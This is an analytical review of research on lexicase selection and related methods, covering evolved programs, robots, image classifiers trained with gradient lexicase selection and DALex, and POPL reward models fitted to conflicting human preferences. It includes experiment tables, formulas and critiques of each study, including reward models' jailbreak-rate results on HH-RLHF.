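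Evolved programs provide evidence against lexicase selection. *On the Generalizability of Programs Synthesized by Grammar-Guided Genetic Programming* (Sobania, 2021) used seven programming exercises to compare it with tournament selection and fitness-proportionate selection, in which a parent's chance of being picked is proportional to its overall score. When an exercise had few possible outputs, such as true or false, programs from lexicase selection tended to fit the training cases and fail on new ones. On one such exercise, the lexicase programs were also longer and had more branches than those from the other methods.

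Luck is a likely reason. A program that guesses true or false at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten given cases. Sobania used populations of 3,000, so if every program guessed, about three would pass all ten. If those ten cases come first and no better program is present, a lucky guesser becomes a parent. Its descendants can then add a branch for each remaining case without capturing the rule. The decision to answer or refuse a prompt also has only two outcomes, so a language model might learn to refuse particular training prompts without recognising what makes them dangerous. Sobania found that generalization improved if the search continued after finding a program that passed every training case, and then returned the smallest such program.

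Another remedy is to filter on batches of cases. According to Geiger and colleagues, lexicase selection can generalize poorly because it often picks a parent after only a few cases. *Lexicase Selection in Learning Classifier Systems* (Aenugu and Spector, 2019) introduced batch-lexicase selection to make the choice depend on more cases. Its classifiers consist of up to 1,000 if-then rules, and every rule that applies to an input votes on its class. A specialist rule can therefore stay useful in the finished system, whereas a specialist program must first evolve the abilities it lacks. Each batch had 100 data points, and a rule survived a batch if its accuracy on that batch was above 0.9.

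Aenugu and Spector compared four selection methods over 50 runs, always testing on held-out inputs. They then repeated the comparison with much less training data.

| Problem | Results with the usual training data | Results with much less training data |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplexer (some bits select which other bit is the answer) | All perfect except fitness-proportionate | Batch-lexicase best, nearly perfect |
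| Parity (is the number of ones odd?) | Most methods did well | Batch-lexicase best, perfect |
| Car ratings (very unequal classes) | Tournament slightly ahead | Batch-lexicase best |
| Digits on a faulty display | Fitness-proportionate best, plain lexicase worst | Fitness-proportionate best, batch-lexicase second |

The multiplexer result with little data is the most impressive. Training used only 2,000 of about a million possible inputs, on a larger version of the problem than the one used with the usual amount of data. Both lexicase methods fitted the training data almost perfectly, but batch-lexicase selection did best on the held-out inputs. Both lexicase methods doubled the training time.

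Geiger and colleagues cite this work as evidence that batches make classifiers more robust to errors in the data. The results on the faulty-display problem support this only in comparison with plain lexicase selection, because selecting in proportion to overall accuracy beat both lexicase methods. Aenugu and Spector attribute the failure of plain lexicase selection to narrow rules, most of which described fewer than five data points. But each of the seven display segments is also wrong with a probability of 10%, so 52% of the inputs contain at least one error, and the results can't show whether the narrow rules or the errors caused the failure.

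Geiger and colleagues also cite experiments in which batches helped evolved programs on three exercises known for poor generalization, with 200 runs per setting. In one exercise, programs had to determine whether three strings were in order of length. With batches of two, 31 runs (15.5%) produced a program that passed the withheld tests, compared with 20 (10%) for single cases, a difference that could be due to chance. On the other two exercises, batches of ten or more clearly raised the share of apparent solutions that worked on new tests. But with batches of 25 or more, few runs succeeded.

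In *A Performance Analysis of Lexicase-Based and Traditional Selection Methods in GP*, Geiger, Sobania and Rothlauf (2026) found that batch methods did best in regression when running times were very short. When every method had the same number of evaluations, epsilon-lexicase selection on samples of cases did best.

The measured results are mixed for new cases of a familiar kind. Selecting on single cases can guide a search well, but it also rewards lucky answers, and batches reduce that problem by bringing back some averaging. Although none of these experiments tested it, a developer who wants to protect a rare safety behaviour would probably do better to write many varied prompts for it. A candidate would then have to handle several of them to keep winning, and lucky passes would count for less.

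### Situations that no case covered

Moore and Stanton (2021), in *Objective Sampling Strategies for Generalized Locomotion Behavior with Lexicase Selection*, tested evolved robots on a task that was not used in selection. They removed the wall and placed the target at one of 100 positions on a semicircle, from the robot's far left to its far right. Robots evolved only on walls could still reach a target straight ahead, but their performance fell drastically as the target was placed farther to the side, and many hardly approached it. Their networks had received the target's direction throughout training, but the target had always been in front of the robots.

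When Moore and Stanton added the 100 target positions to the training cases, the robots handled them almost perfectly by round 500, but after 5,000 rounds these robots were significantly worse at crossing walls than robots evolved on walls alone. With 10,000 rounds, the difference was no longer significant.

Lexicase selection offers no more protection than averaging in situations that no test case covers, because it treats candidates with the same scores alike, even if one would behave dangerously there. An untested ability can still appear as a by-product, as walking straight ahead did for the robots. A varied population may also include a candidate that handles an untested situation, but a developer can't identify it without a test.

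The same experiments also confirm that a test case contributes little to selection until some candidates start to pass it. Walls of medium height removed the most candidates from the pool, while the tallest walls removed few because most robots failed to cross them.

### A changed mix of familiar cases

Preserving a model's ability to handle a rare case should help most when that case becomes common. Suppose one training prompt in 1,000 describes a medical emergency, and a hospital later uses the model on a helpline where one message in ten does. Model X handles all of the ordinary prompts correctly but none of the emergencies, while Model Y handles all of the emergencies but only 99% of the ordinary prompts.

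| Share of emergencies | Model X correct | Model Y correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| 1% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 99.1% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 99.5% |

X has the better average on the training mix, but on the helpline it gets about eleven times as many messages wrong as Y, and all of its errors are missed emergencies. These figures are calculated for two imagined models, and none of the experiments described here trained on one mix and tested on another. Aenugu and Spector were partly concerned with training data biased toward one type of input, but they discarded data at random, which leaves the mix roughly the same. They also reported overall accuracy on the car ratings, which can hide failures on the rare classes.

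The robot results give some indirect support. Robots from the random and cyclical schedules had trouble with walls in the upper half of the range, while most runs of the best lexicase setting produced a robot that crossed every height. The gap between these methods would therefore widen if robots faced only tall walls. But all 100 heights were equally common in training, so the experiment doesn't test whether robots keep an ability that training seldom uses.

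In one version of the 2021 experiment, Moore and Stanton changed the mix during training by selecting only on walls for 50 rounds, then only on target positions for 50 rounds, and so on. The final robots did about as well on both tasks as robots trained on a constant mixture. Abilities can therefore survive long periods without selection, a better result than the earlier calculation suggests for a specialist with no other strengths. Moore and Stanton think the overlap between the two tasks may have helped, since both require walking to a target. Recognising a rare emergency may overlap much less with answering ordinary prompts, in which case a model would lose that ability more easily.

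The benefit also depends on finding a single model like Y. Moore and Stanton, in *When Specialists Transition to Generalists*, tracked how the robot populations changed. After 125 rounds of one run, some robots could cross only a few scattered heights. By round 5,000, the populations consisted mainly of generalists, and no lasting groups of specialists had formed. A developer who notices a change in the mix therefore can't count on finding the right specialist in the final population. Even if it contains a model like Y, choosing the release by its average on the training mix would still favour X.

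A change in the mix of prompts also makes the mistakes that lexicase selection protects more harmful. If it keeps a model that refuses a certain harmless medical question because one training prompt had the wrong label, the error hardly matters while such questions are rare, but on the hospital's helpline it could affect patients every day.

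## Image classifiers trained by gradient descent and lexicase selection

The programs and robots described so far improved only by random change and selection. Developers instead train neural networks, including language models, by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss depends on each parameter and adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it. In *Optimizing Neural Networks with Gradient Lexicase Selection*, Ding and Spector (2023) trained image classifiers by using gradient descent in place of random mutation and lexicase selection to choose among the resulting networks.

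In slides on the method, Ding and Spector illustrate the problem with five images. A network gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on four of them and 0.1 on the fifth, so its total log loss is 2.724. Raising the four 0.9 probabilities to 0.99 lowers the loss to 2.343, although the fifth image is still wrong. A network with a probability of 0.6 on every image gets all five right, but its loss is 2.554, which is higher than 2.343.

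The example shows how the loss ranks two networks, but training would continue. The fifth image now has a pull of 0.9 and the other four have a combined pull of 0.04, so a network with enough capacity would usually correct the mistake.

### How one round works

1. Make several copies of the current network. Ding and Spector used four in their main experiments.
2. Divide the training images at random into as many equal parts as there are copies. Train each copy on its own part by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes each step on a small random batch.
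3. Choose one copy by lexicase selection, with every training image as a pass-or-fail case.
4. Make new copies of the winner and start again.

Ding and Spector changed what happens when all the remaining copies get an image wrong. Standard lexicase selection keeps them all and moves on to the next image, but their version immediately picks one at random. This saves time early in training, when the copies get few images right, and Ding and Spector saw no noticeable effect on final accuracy.

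The change could still matter for a rare image. Suppose all four copies fail the same 500 of 50,000 training images, and only one copy passes a certain rare image. The rare image can affect the choice only if it comes before all 500 in the random order, which has a 1 in 501 chance. Under the standard rule, those 500 images would have no effect.

A bigger difference from the experiments with evolved programs is that each round has only one parent. With 1,000 selections per round, the all-rounder A and the specialist C in the four-case example could both have descendants. Here, C would have a 1/4 chance of winning a round, and if it lost, its ability would be gone unless gradient descent rebuilt it. Gradient lexicase selection therefore can't maintain a varied population from round to round, which is how lexicase selection protects specialists elsewhere.

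A rare image can have more influence late in training. If the copies disagree on only ten images and all classify the rest correctly, the first of the ten to come up removes at least one copy. Each of the ten has a one in ten chance of being first, however many other images there are.

### Results and controls

The main test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Ding and Spector trained seven networks with plain SGD and with their method. They also ran two controls that trained the copies in the same way but chose the parent either at random or by a tournament on average accuracy. The table gives the percentage of test images each network classified correctly, averaged over three runs.

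| Network | Plain SGD | Random choice | Tournament | Lexicase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 92.85 | 92.97 | 93.12 | 93.40 |
| ResNet18 | 94.82 | 94.99 | 94.90 | 95.35 |
| ResNet50 | 94.63 | 94.75 | 94.77 | 94.98 |
| DenseNet121 | 95.06 | 95.13 | 95.12 | 95.38 |
| MobileNetV2 | 94.37 | 94.02 | 93.91 | 93.97 |
| SENet18 | 94.69 | 95.04 | 95.01 | 95.37 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 92.60 | 92.77 | 92.83 | 93.00 |

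Lexicase selection improved six of the seven networks. The gains were small. ResNet18, for example, got about 53 more of the 10,000 test images right. On the same six networks, lexicase selection also beat both controls, while tournaments did no better on average than picking a copy at random. This is fairly good evidence that selecting on single images helped in a way that selecting on the average did not, though three runs per setting is few for differences this small.

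MobileNetV2's accuracy fell from 94.37% to 93.97%. Ding and Spector suspect that its size limits its accuracy, since it has less than a tenth as many parameters as the other networks and its designers had already optimized it heavily. But both controls lowered its accuracy by about as much, so the cause is probably training on separate parts of the data rather than lexicase selection.

The results on other image datasets are weaker. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the same six networks gained between 0.25 and 0.63 percentage points, but each gain was smaller than the standard deviation between runs for at least one of the two methods. On SVHN, which contains photographs of street numbers, five networks improved and two got worse, and no change exceeded 0.2 points.

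Ding and Spector tried two, four, six and eight copies with two of the networks and found that adding copies did not consistently help. Every setting beat plain SGD, but VGG16 did best with six copies and ResNet18 with two. Adding copies leaves less data for each one, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of population size. Still, preserving many specialists doesn't easily explain a gain with only two copies.

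The method's results also depended on how it handled momentum, a standard addition to SGD that carries part of each step over into the next. Resetting momentum every round worked best. Without momentum, ResNet18 reached only 94.77%, slightly below plain SGD with momentum.

Plain training made 200 passes through the data, and training with four copies made 1,000. Each copy saw only a quarter of the images per pass, so the surviving line received about 250 passes' worth of training, but total computation was about five times that of plain training. Ding and Spector treat the random control as SGD with the same amount of computation. But that control discards three quarters of its training, so it doesn't show what one network could achieve with five times as much computation.

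### Rare images

Ding and Spector report only overall accuracy, not accuracy on individual classes or unusual images. The classes in CIFAR-10 are also equally common, so the main test had no rare class on which accuracy could drop. The 53 additional images that ResNet18 classified correctly may have been unusual ones, but the network could also have become less accurate on some rare kind of image while improving more on others.

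They found that ResNet18's internal activations on 100 test images varied more after lexicase training, and they interpret this as a sign of more diverse representations. The result doesn't show which images the network learned to classify. They suggest the method could be worth the extra computation in safety-critical applications such as autonomous vehicles, where accuracy in rare situations would matter most.

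It would be easy to test directly whether selecting on single images helps with rare classes. For a different purpose, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, built a set of handwritten digits in which half the images belong to ten common classes, with about 5,000 images each. The other half belong to about 10,000 rare classes with five images each, made by adding a barcode to copies of existing images. Plain gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half. Gradient lexicase selection and its two controls could be run on the same kind of data.

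### Plexicase and DALex

Filtering on one image at a time is slow, and two later methods imitate lexicase selection with less computation. Ding, Pantridge and Spector (2023), in *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection*, estimate each candidate's chance of selection and then draw all the parents from those estimates. Their method, called plexicase, first removes every candidate that another one dominates or that is not best in the population on any case. For each remaining candidate $i$, it counts the number $E_i$ of cases on which $i$ is best. The estimated chance of selecting $i$ is

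$$P(i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\,:\,i \in B_j} \frac{E_i}{\sum_{k \in B_j} E_k}$$

where $n$ is the number of cases and $B_j$ the set of remaining candidates that are best on case $j$. Each case thus has an equal share of the total probability, which the candidates that are best on it divide in proportion to their counts.

In the earlier example, A passes cases 1 to 3 and D passes cases 1 and 4. They split case 1 in the ratio 3 to 2, A gets all of cases 2 and 3, and D gets all of case 4. The estimates are 65% for A and 35% for D, close to the exact values of 2/3 and 1/3.

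Plexicase can also raise the probabilities to a power $\alpha$ and rescale them to add up to 1. With $\alpha = 2$, the specialist C's chance against A falls from 25% to 10%, so a large $\alpha$ protects rare abilities less. On one programming exercise, finding the median of three numbers, raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 2 increased successful runs from 61 to 96 out of 100.

Plexicase made selection up to ten times faster on programming exercises. Ding and colleagues also reported that, when both methods used a random quarter of the cases, plexicase had significantly more successful runs than lexicase selection on two of seven exercises. That advantage disappeared when Ni, Ding and Spector (2024) fixed a bug in the sampling code and repeated the comparison in *DALex*. On the median exercise, lexicase selection then succeeded in all 100 runs and plexicase in 60. Ding and colleagues did not test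 plexicase on neural networks. It would probably save little time in gradient lexicase selection, where each round needs only one parent.

DALex, the method that Ni and colleagues propose, goes back to adding up errors but uses new random weights for every selection. It draws a score $s_j$ for each case from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, turns the scores into weights, and picks the candidate with the lowest weighted error:

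$$w_j = \frac{\exp(s_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} \exp(s_k)}, \qquad \text{parent} = \arg\min_i \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\, E_{ij}$$

Here $E_{ij}$ is the error of candidate $i$ on case $j$. The spread $\sigma$, which Ni and colleagues call the particularity pressure, determines how unequal the weights are. If $\sigma$ is 0, every case has a weight of $1/n$ and the method selects on the average error. If $\sigma$ is very large, each case outweighs all the lighter ones combined, and the result is the same as filtering on the cases in random order. A gap of 20 between two scores makes one weight about 485 million times the other.

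In the four-case example, A fails only the safety case and C passes only that one. C has the lower weighted error exactly when the safety case has more than half of the total weight. This never happens at $\sigma = 0$, but it happens in roughly one draw in eight at $\sigma = 1$ and one in four when $\sigma$ is very large, the same rate as under lexicase selection. B never wins, because A's weighted error is always lower. With a moderate $\sigma$, DALex can also select candidates that do well across the cases but that lexicase selection passes over.

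On seven programming exercises with $\sigma = 20$, DALex succeeded about as often as lexicase selection and made selection up to five times faster. For image classification, Ni and colleagues used DALex in gradient lexicase selection with $\sigma = 200$ and four copies, and ran each setting ten times on CIFAR-10.

| Training | VGG16 accuracy | VGG16 hours | ResNet18 accuracy | ResNet18 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
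| Plain SGD | 92.8% | 0.96 | 93.8% | 1.0 |
| Lexicase | 93.7% | 11.1 | 95.1% | 29 |
| DALex | 93.7% | 8.7 | 95.3% | 9.1 |

DALex was as accurate as lexicase selection and took less than a third of the time on ResNet18. It can test images in large batches, which suits graphics processors, while lexicase selection tested them one by one. Late in training, the networks got nearly every training image right, so lexicase selection also had to go through many images to find one that some networks got right and others got wrong. Even DALex took about nine times as long as plain SGD. These results come from ten runs, so they are stronger evidence that the method improves overall accuracy, although ResNet18's larger gain is partly due to a weaker baseline than in the original experiment. Ni and colleagues did not report accuracy on rare images either.

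They conclude that ordinary selection methods are held back by adding up errors only once, before selection starts, because this discards the information about individual cases. They don't think adding up errors is itself the problem.

### Random weights on a single model

If random loss weights are enough, a developer might try to save compute by training one model instead of several copies and drawing new loss weights at every gradient step. Ni and colleagues propose random loss weights for deep learning, but as a source of useful randomness, not to protect rare cases.

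Let $\ell_j(\theta)$ be the loss on case $j$ for a model with parameters $\theta$, and draw the weights as in DALex. The scores all come from the same distribution, so every weight has the same expected value $c$. The weights always add up to 1, which means that $nc = 1$ and $c = 1/n$. Because the draw doesn't depend on the current parameters, the expected gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \nabla \ell_j(\theta)\Big] = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}[w_j]\, \nabla \ell_j(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla \ell_j(\theta)$$

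For any $\sigma$, this is the gradient of the ordinary average. A single safety case among 1,000 gets a very large weight in about one step out of 1,000 and almost none in the others, so its expected share of the training is still 0.1%.

Ordinary SGD already trains with random case weights, as Wu, Hu and colleagues (2019) describe in *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD*. Each case in a batch of $b$ gets a weight of $1/b$ and all other cases get 0, and the expected weight is again $1/n$. When $\sigma$ is very large, random weighting is the same as SGD with one case per step.

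The same weights have a different effect in selection because DALex compares the candidates and chooses one after each draw. C wins a quarter of the time, even though its expected weighted error is 3/4 and A's is 1/4, the same as their ordinary averages. Selecting on expected error would always choose A. Training a single model involves no choice between candidates. A step that favours the safety case moves the model slightly in one direction, and later steps for the other cases can move it back.

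The benefit of random priorities must therefore come mainly from choosing among competing candidates. Ding and Spector's random control, which amounts to training one network on a new random quarter of the images each round, supports this. It improved six of the networks by 0.07 to 0.35 points over plain SGD, and choosing the copy by lexicase selection instead added another 0.23 to 0.43 points.

The derivation covers only weights that treat all cases alike and don't depend on the model's results. Giving more weight to the cases the model fails changes the expected gradient.

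### Large steps and adaptive optimizers

The expected gradient alone doesn't determine where training ends, because randomness also affects the path. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021) proved that with small but finite steps, the average path of SGD follows a modified loss, which adds a penalty on large gradients of individual batches. This penalty grows with the step size. Random case weights might have a similar effect. Under the log loss, that could help a rare case, since a case the model gets wrong usually keeps a large gradient. Under a reward of 1 for a right response, that gradient nearly vanishes, so the failure would add little to the penalty.

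Experiments that randomly weight the losses used to train one model have found only small gains. In *Reasonable Effectiveness of Random Weighting*, Lin, Ye and colleagues (2021) trained networks on several tasks at once and drew new task weights at every step, using the same kind of formula as DALex. Accuracy on 40 facial attributes rose from 90.70% to 90.73%, and results on three tasks about indoor scenes improved by about 1% on average. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) retested random weighting and several more complex methods, and found that none consistently beat the plain sum of the losses. They attribute much of the methods' effect to reduced overfitting, which can also be achieved with techniques that need less computation. Both studies weighted whole tasks, so their results provide little evidence about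 rare cases within a task.

Adaptive optimizers are a larger gap in the argument. Adam, commonly used to train language models, scales each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Kunstner and colleagues found that Adam made progress on rare words when training a small GPT-2 model, while SGD made little or none. They reproduced the effect with sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient. In the earlier example, a rare case with its own parameter needed about 5,600 steps to reach 50%, compared with 6 for the common cases. Sign descent would bring both to 50% in the same number of steps, but it would not resolve conflicts in which rare and common cases push the same parameter in opposite directions.

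With such an optimizer, the expected gradient no longer determines the expected step, and random weights could even hurt the rare case. Suppose nine common cases each pull a parameter upward with strength 1, and a rare case pulls it downward with strength 20. The average pull is 1.1 downward, so sign descent on the average moves the parameter down, which helps the rare case. If random weights put nearly all the weight on one case per step, nine steps out of ten go up and one goes down, all of the same length, so the parameter drifts up. Adam smooths its gradients over several steps, which should weaken this effect, but these experiments did not measure how much of it would remain.

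## Reward models learned from conflicting human preferences

The programs, robots and classifiers described so far learned from cases with known right answers. Human preferences often have no right answer, because two people can reasonably choose differently between the same two responses. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Boldi, Ding et al., 2024) applied lexicase selection to this problem by treating every preference as a separate case. Its method, Pareto Optimal Preference Learning (POPL), changes how developers fit the reward model, which is where the usual pipeline first averages over annotators.

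### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The data don't record income, so the reward model learns to give lower scores to responses that mention the grant. Training the chatbot on that reward helps most users slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money.

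The standard an annotator applies can also be hidden context. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that when Anthropic collected preferences for an early assistant, it mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Two careful annotators could therefore give opposite answers to the same question.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved what the usual training does with such data. With unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, named after a voting rule:

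$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible responses and $p(a,b)$ is the share of judgements that favour $a$ over $b$, with a tie counting as one half. The Borda count ignores how strongly each annotator prefers one response to another. In an example from their proof, response $a$ is worth 10 to 60% of annotators and 0 to the rest, $b$ is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and $c$ is worth 2 to everyone. Response $a$ has the highest average value, and 60% of annotators prefer it to each rival. But 90% prefer $b$ to $c$, which raises $b$'s Borda count to 0.60, above $a$'s 0.57, so the reward model ranks $b$ first.

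They also proved that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone. If annotators split evenly between two responses, the data look the same whether the losing half would suffer a little or a lot. This limit also applies to lexicase selection, because a comparison records that an annotator rejected a response but not how dangerous the annotator thought it was.

### Scoring each response by a distribution

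The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning (DPL), gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version, the model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response, and the probability that an annotator prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The categorical version instead spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores. Responses that divide annotators tend to get a wide distribution, and more data won't necessarily narrow it.

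A developer can then score each response cautiously, by a low percentile of its distribution. In one example, a prompt asked for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The harmful article had a higher mean score than a refusal but a wider distribution, so it scored below the refusal at the low percentile.

### How POPL works

DPL stores a separate distribution for each response or situation, while POPL keeps a population of complete reward functions. The difference matters when outcomes add up over several steps. Suppose situations A and B are each worth 1 to one group of people and 0 to another group of the same size, and situation C is worth 0 to the first group and 1 to the second. All three have the same distribution of values. But visiting A and then B gives the first group 2 and the second group 0, while visiting A and then C gives each group 1. These two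 paths are indistinguishable from the separate distributions alone, but not from a population that contains one reward function for each group.

The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Start with a population of randomly initialized reward functions.
2. Use lexicase selection to pick as many parents as there are places in the population, with each preference as a pass-or-fail case. A reward function passes if it scores the preferred response higher.
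3. Add Gaussian noise to the weights of each parent. These altered copies are the next population.
4. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

When two annotators disagree about the same pair of responses, the preference that comes first in the random order determines which reward functions remain, and the other then eliminates no more of them. Different orders put different annotators first, so reward functions for both sides can survive, much as a population of programs can include candidates suited to contradictory cases.

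To allow for careless annotators, Boldi and colleagues also use a version in which passing is partly random. A reward function that scores the preferred response far higher almost always passes, and one that scores the two responses about equally passes half the time. This makes selection more tolerant of annotators' errors, but a specialist can also fail the preference it represents. If it scores the preferred response 2 points higher, the standard formula gives it a 12% chance of failing.

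POPL gives little protection to a single preference in a large dataset. Suppose there are 1,000 reward functions and 100,000 preferences, and each preference removes half of the remaining pool, so that about ten preferences decide each selection. Over the 1,000 selections in a round, a given preference has a 1% chance of ever coming first and about a 10% chance of ever being among the first ten. A view reflected in thousands of preferences would easily survive, but the view of one annotator who noticed a danger in one response probably would not.

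### Simulated annotators

The simplest experiment repeats one by Siththaranjan and colleagues. Each alternative is a number from 0 to 1, and two groups of equal size assign values to the alternatives. Both groups value an alternative below 0.8 at the number itself. At 0.8 and above, one group values it at twice the number and the other at zero. The Borda formula gives the alternatives in this upper range scores between 0.45 and 0.55, which places them in the middle of the ranking, where neither group would put them.

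Boldi and colleagues ran POPL with 100 reward functions for 100 rounds. They compared it with Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (B-REx), which samples reward functions according to how well they explain all the preferences together. They picked a reward function for each group using a small set of that group's preferences, 2% of the size of the training set. POPL's population contained a good reward function for each group, while B-REx's samples contained one only for the group that likes the top alternatives.

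In the grid-world experiment, an agent has to reach a goal through one of two doors, and each group of annotators prefers a different door. The candidates are policies, which choose the agent's actions, and a policy passes a preference if it is more likely to produce the preferred behaviour than the rejected one. POPL found policies for both doors. The comparison method trained 500 copies of the last layer by gradient descent on the pooled preferences, and all of them favoured the same group. This is a weak comparison, because training many copies on the same pooled objective does little to make them differ.

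The robot experiment is closest to a safety problem. One group of simulated annotators wanted a robot arm to finish its task quickly, and the other wanted slow, safe movements. Over ten random seeds, POPL tended to find better policies for each group than the gradient method did, and better compromises between the two groups.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that lexicase selection can separate two conflicting standards without labels showing who holds which. Choosing the right candidate afterwards still required preferences from a known group. Boldi and colleagues don't report what happens when one group is a small minority, which would be the closest test of whether POPL keeps rare safety judgements.

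### The language-model experiment

For their language model experiments, Boldi and colleagues used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. Annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but the reward model's training data doesn't show which standard applied to each.

In the original data, a model can guess which standard the annotators used from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness half try to elicit harmful behaviour. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that their models did this, which removed the conflict they wanted to study. They therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the original annotators, it agreed with them only 63% of the time.

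POPL started from the preference model that Siththaranjan and colleagues had fine-tuned from the language model Llama-2-7B. Boldi and colleagues froze everything except the last layer, which turns the model's internal features into a score. They evolved 1,000 versions of that layer for 100 rounds and drew 100 of them at random from the final population. They report that this takes less than an hour on one A100 graphics processor. They scored each response by its mean reward across the 100 versions or, for fairness, by the 10th percentile.

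They report two measures. The jailbreak rate is the percentage of 187 response pairs in which the reward model gives the harmful response a higher score than the safe one. Each pair responds to a jailbreak prompt, which is designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and one response comes from ChatGPT and the other from Claude. Helpfulness accuracy is the percentage of comparisons in the helpfulness test set in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response people preferred. Guessing would give about 50% on both.

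| Method | Training data | Scored by | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful only | single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmless only | single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | Both | mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| | | 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL | Both | mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
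| | | 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |
| B-REx | Both | mean | 28.3% | 67.5% |
| | | 10th percentile | 27.8% | 50.4% |
| POPL | Both | mean | 17.6% | 66.1% |
| | | 10th percentile | 15.0% | 65.7% |

Scored by the mean, POPL preferred the harmful response in 33 of the 187 pairs (17.6%), compared with 47 for standard training, and its helpfulness accuracy was 2.1 points lower. A model trained only on harmlessness did far better on jailbreaks but was useless for judging helpfulness. Using that model for a random 35% of judgements and the standard one for the rest would match POPL's jailbreak rate, but helpfulness accuracy would be only about 62%, so POPL's compromise was better. A standard model trained with extra weight on harmlessness might have done as well as POPL, but Boldi and colleagues did not include one.

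Categorical DPL did slightly better than POPL when each used its cautious scoring, by 25 pairs to 28. That difference is too small to rank the two methods, and the percentiles also differ. The DPL figures match those that Siththaranjan and colleagues published for the 1st percentile, a more cautious setting than the 10th. POPL's theoretical advantage over DPL also doesn't apply here because, as Boldi and colleagues acknowledge, a separate distribution for each response is enough when a model gives one response and the episode ends.

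Most of POPL's improvement didn't depend on keeping several scoring layers. The last layer in the original preference model is linear, so averaging the scores of 100 such layers ranks any two responses exactly as a single layer with the averaged weights would. A developer could therefore get the 17.6% result from one ordinary reward model and use the 100 layers only to find its weights. Taking the 10th percentile of the scores does use the differences between the layers, but it corrected only five more pairs.

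The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of lexicase selection, because no run evolved the last layer by selecting on average accuracy. The nearest comparison is B-REx, which also varied only the last layer but judged each version by all the preferences together. It did worse than standard training on both measures. That is some evidence for selecting on single preferences, although B-REx also searches differently.

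Two larger gaps remain for safety training. First, nobody trained a chatbot on POPL's reward, so the jailbreak rate doesn't measure how often a chatbot would give harmful answers. Reinforcement learning might find harmful responses that the reward model scores too highly and that are unlike anything in the 187 pairs. Second, half of the training comparisons concerned harm, so harmlessness was not a rare case that averaging could easily hide.

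### What the theorem guarantees

Boldi and colleagues prove that if the preferences contain no noise, the best policy for each group of annotators is Pareto-optimal among all possible policies. Lexicase selection picks only Pareto-optimal candidates, so this result seems to explain why the population should come to include each group's best policy.

Their definition of Pareto-optimality is stricter than the usual one, though. A policy counts only if it passes some preference that every other policy fails. Three policies and three preferences are enough to show the difference.

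| Policy | Preference 1 | Preference 2 | Preference 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | pass | pass | fail |
| Y | fail | pass | pass |
| Z | pass | fail | pass |

No policy dominates another, so all three are Pareto-optimal in the usual sense, and lexicase selection picks each with probability 1/3. Under the strict definition none of them qualifies, because each preference has two policies that pass it. Among all possible policies, almost no policy could qualify, since a slightly altered copy of a policy passes the same preferences. The proof relies on ordinary dominance, so the theorem is best read with the usual definition.

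Even then, it also assumes that each group has judged the pairs on which it disagrees with the others. Suppose cautious annotators judge only prompt 1 and permissive annotators judge only prompt 2. The cautious group would have preferred a refusal on prompt 2, but the data doesn't record that preference. Their best policy refuses on prompt 2 and so fails the permissive group's preference. A policy that passes both recorded preferences dominates it, so the cautious group's best policy is not Pareto-optimal. The original HH-RLHF data had much the same structure, with different standards applied to different kinds of prompts.

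Labeling noise invalidates the result in a similar way. If a group's annotator clicks the wrong button once, the group's true reward function fails that preference. A function that reproduces the mistake and otherwise agrees with the group then dominates the true one. The language-model data are quite noisy because half of the labels came from GPT-3.5, which often disagreed with the human annotators even when it applied the same standard.

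The theorem also doesn't hold in reverse, because a Pareto-optimal candidate need not represent any group. Suppose two groups disagree about every one of 20 pairs of responses. A reward function must match one group's preference on each pair, which allows 2²⁰ combinations, about a million. None of them dominates another, but only two match one group on every pair. If the population contained all of them, lexicase selection would pick one at random, and it would typically agree with each group on about half the pairs.

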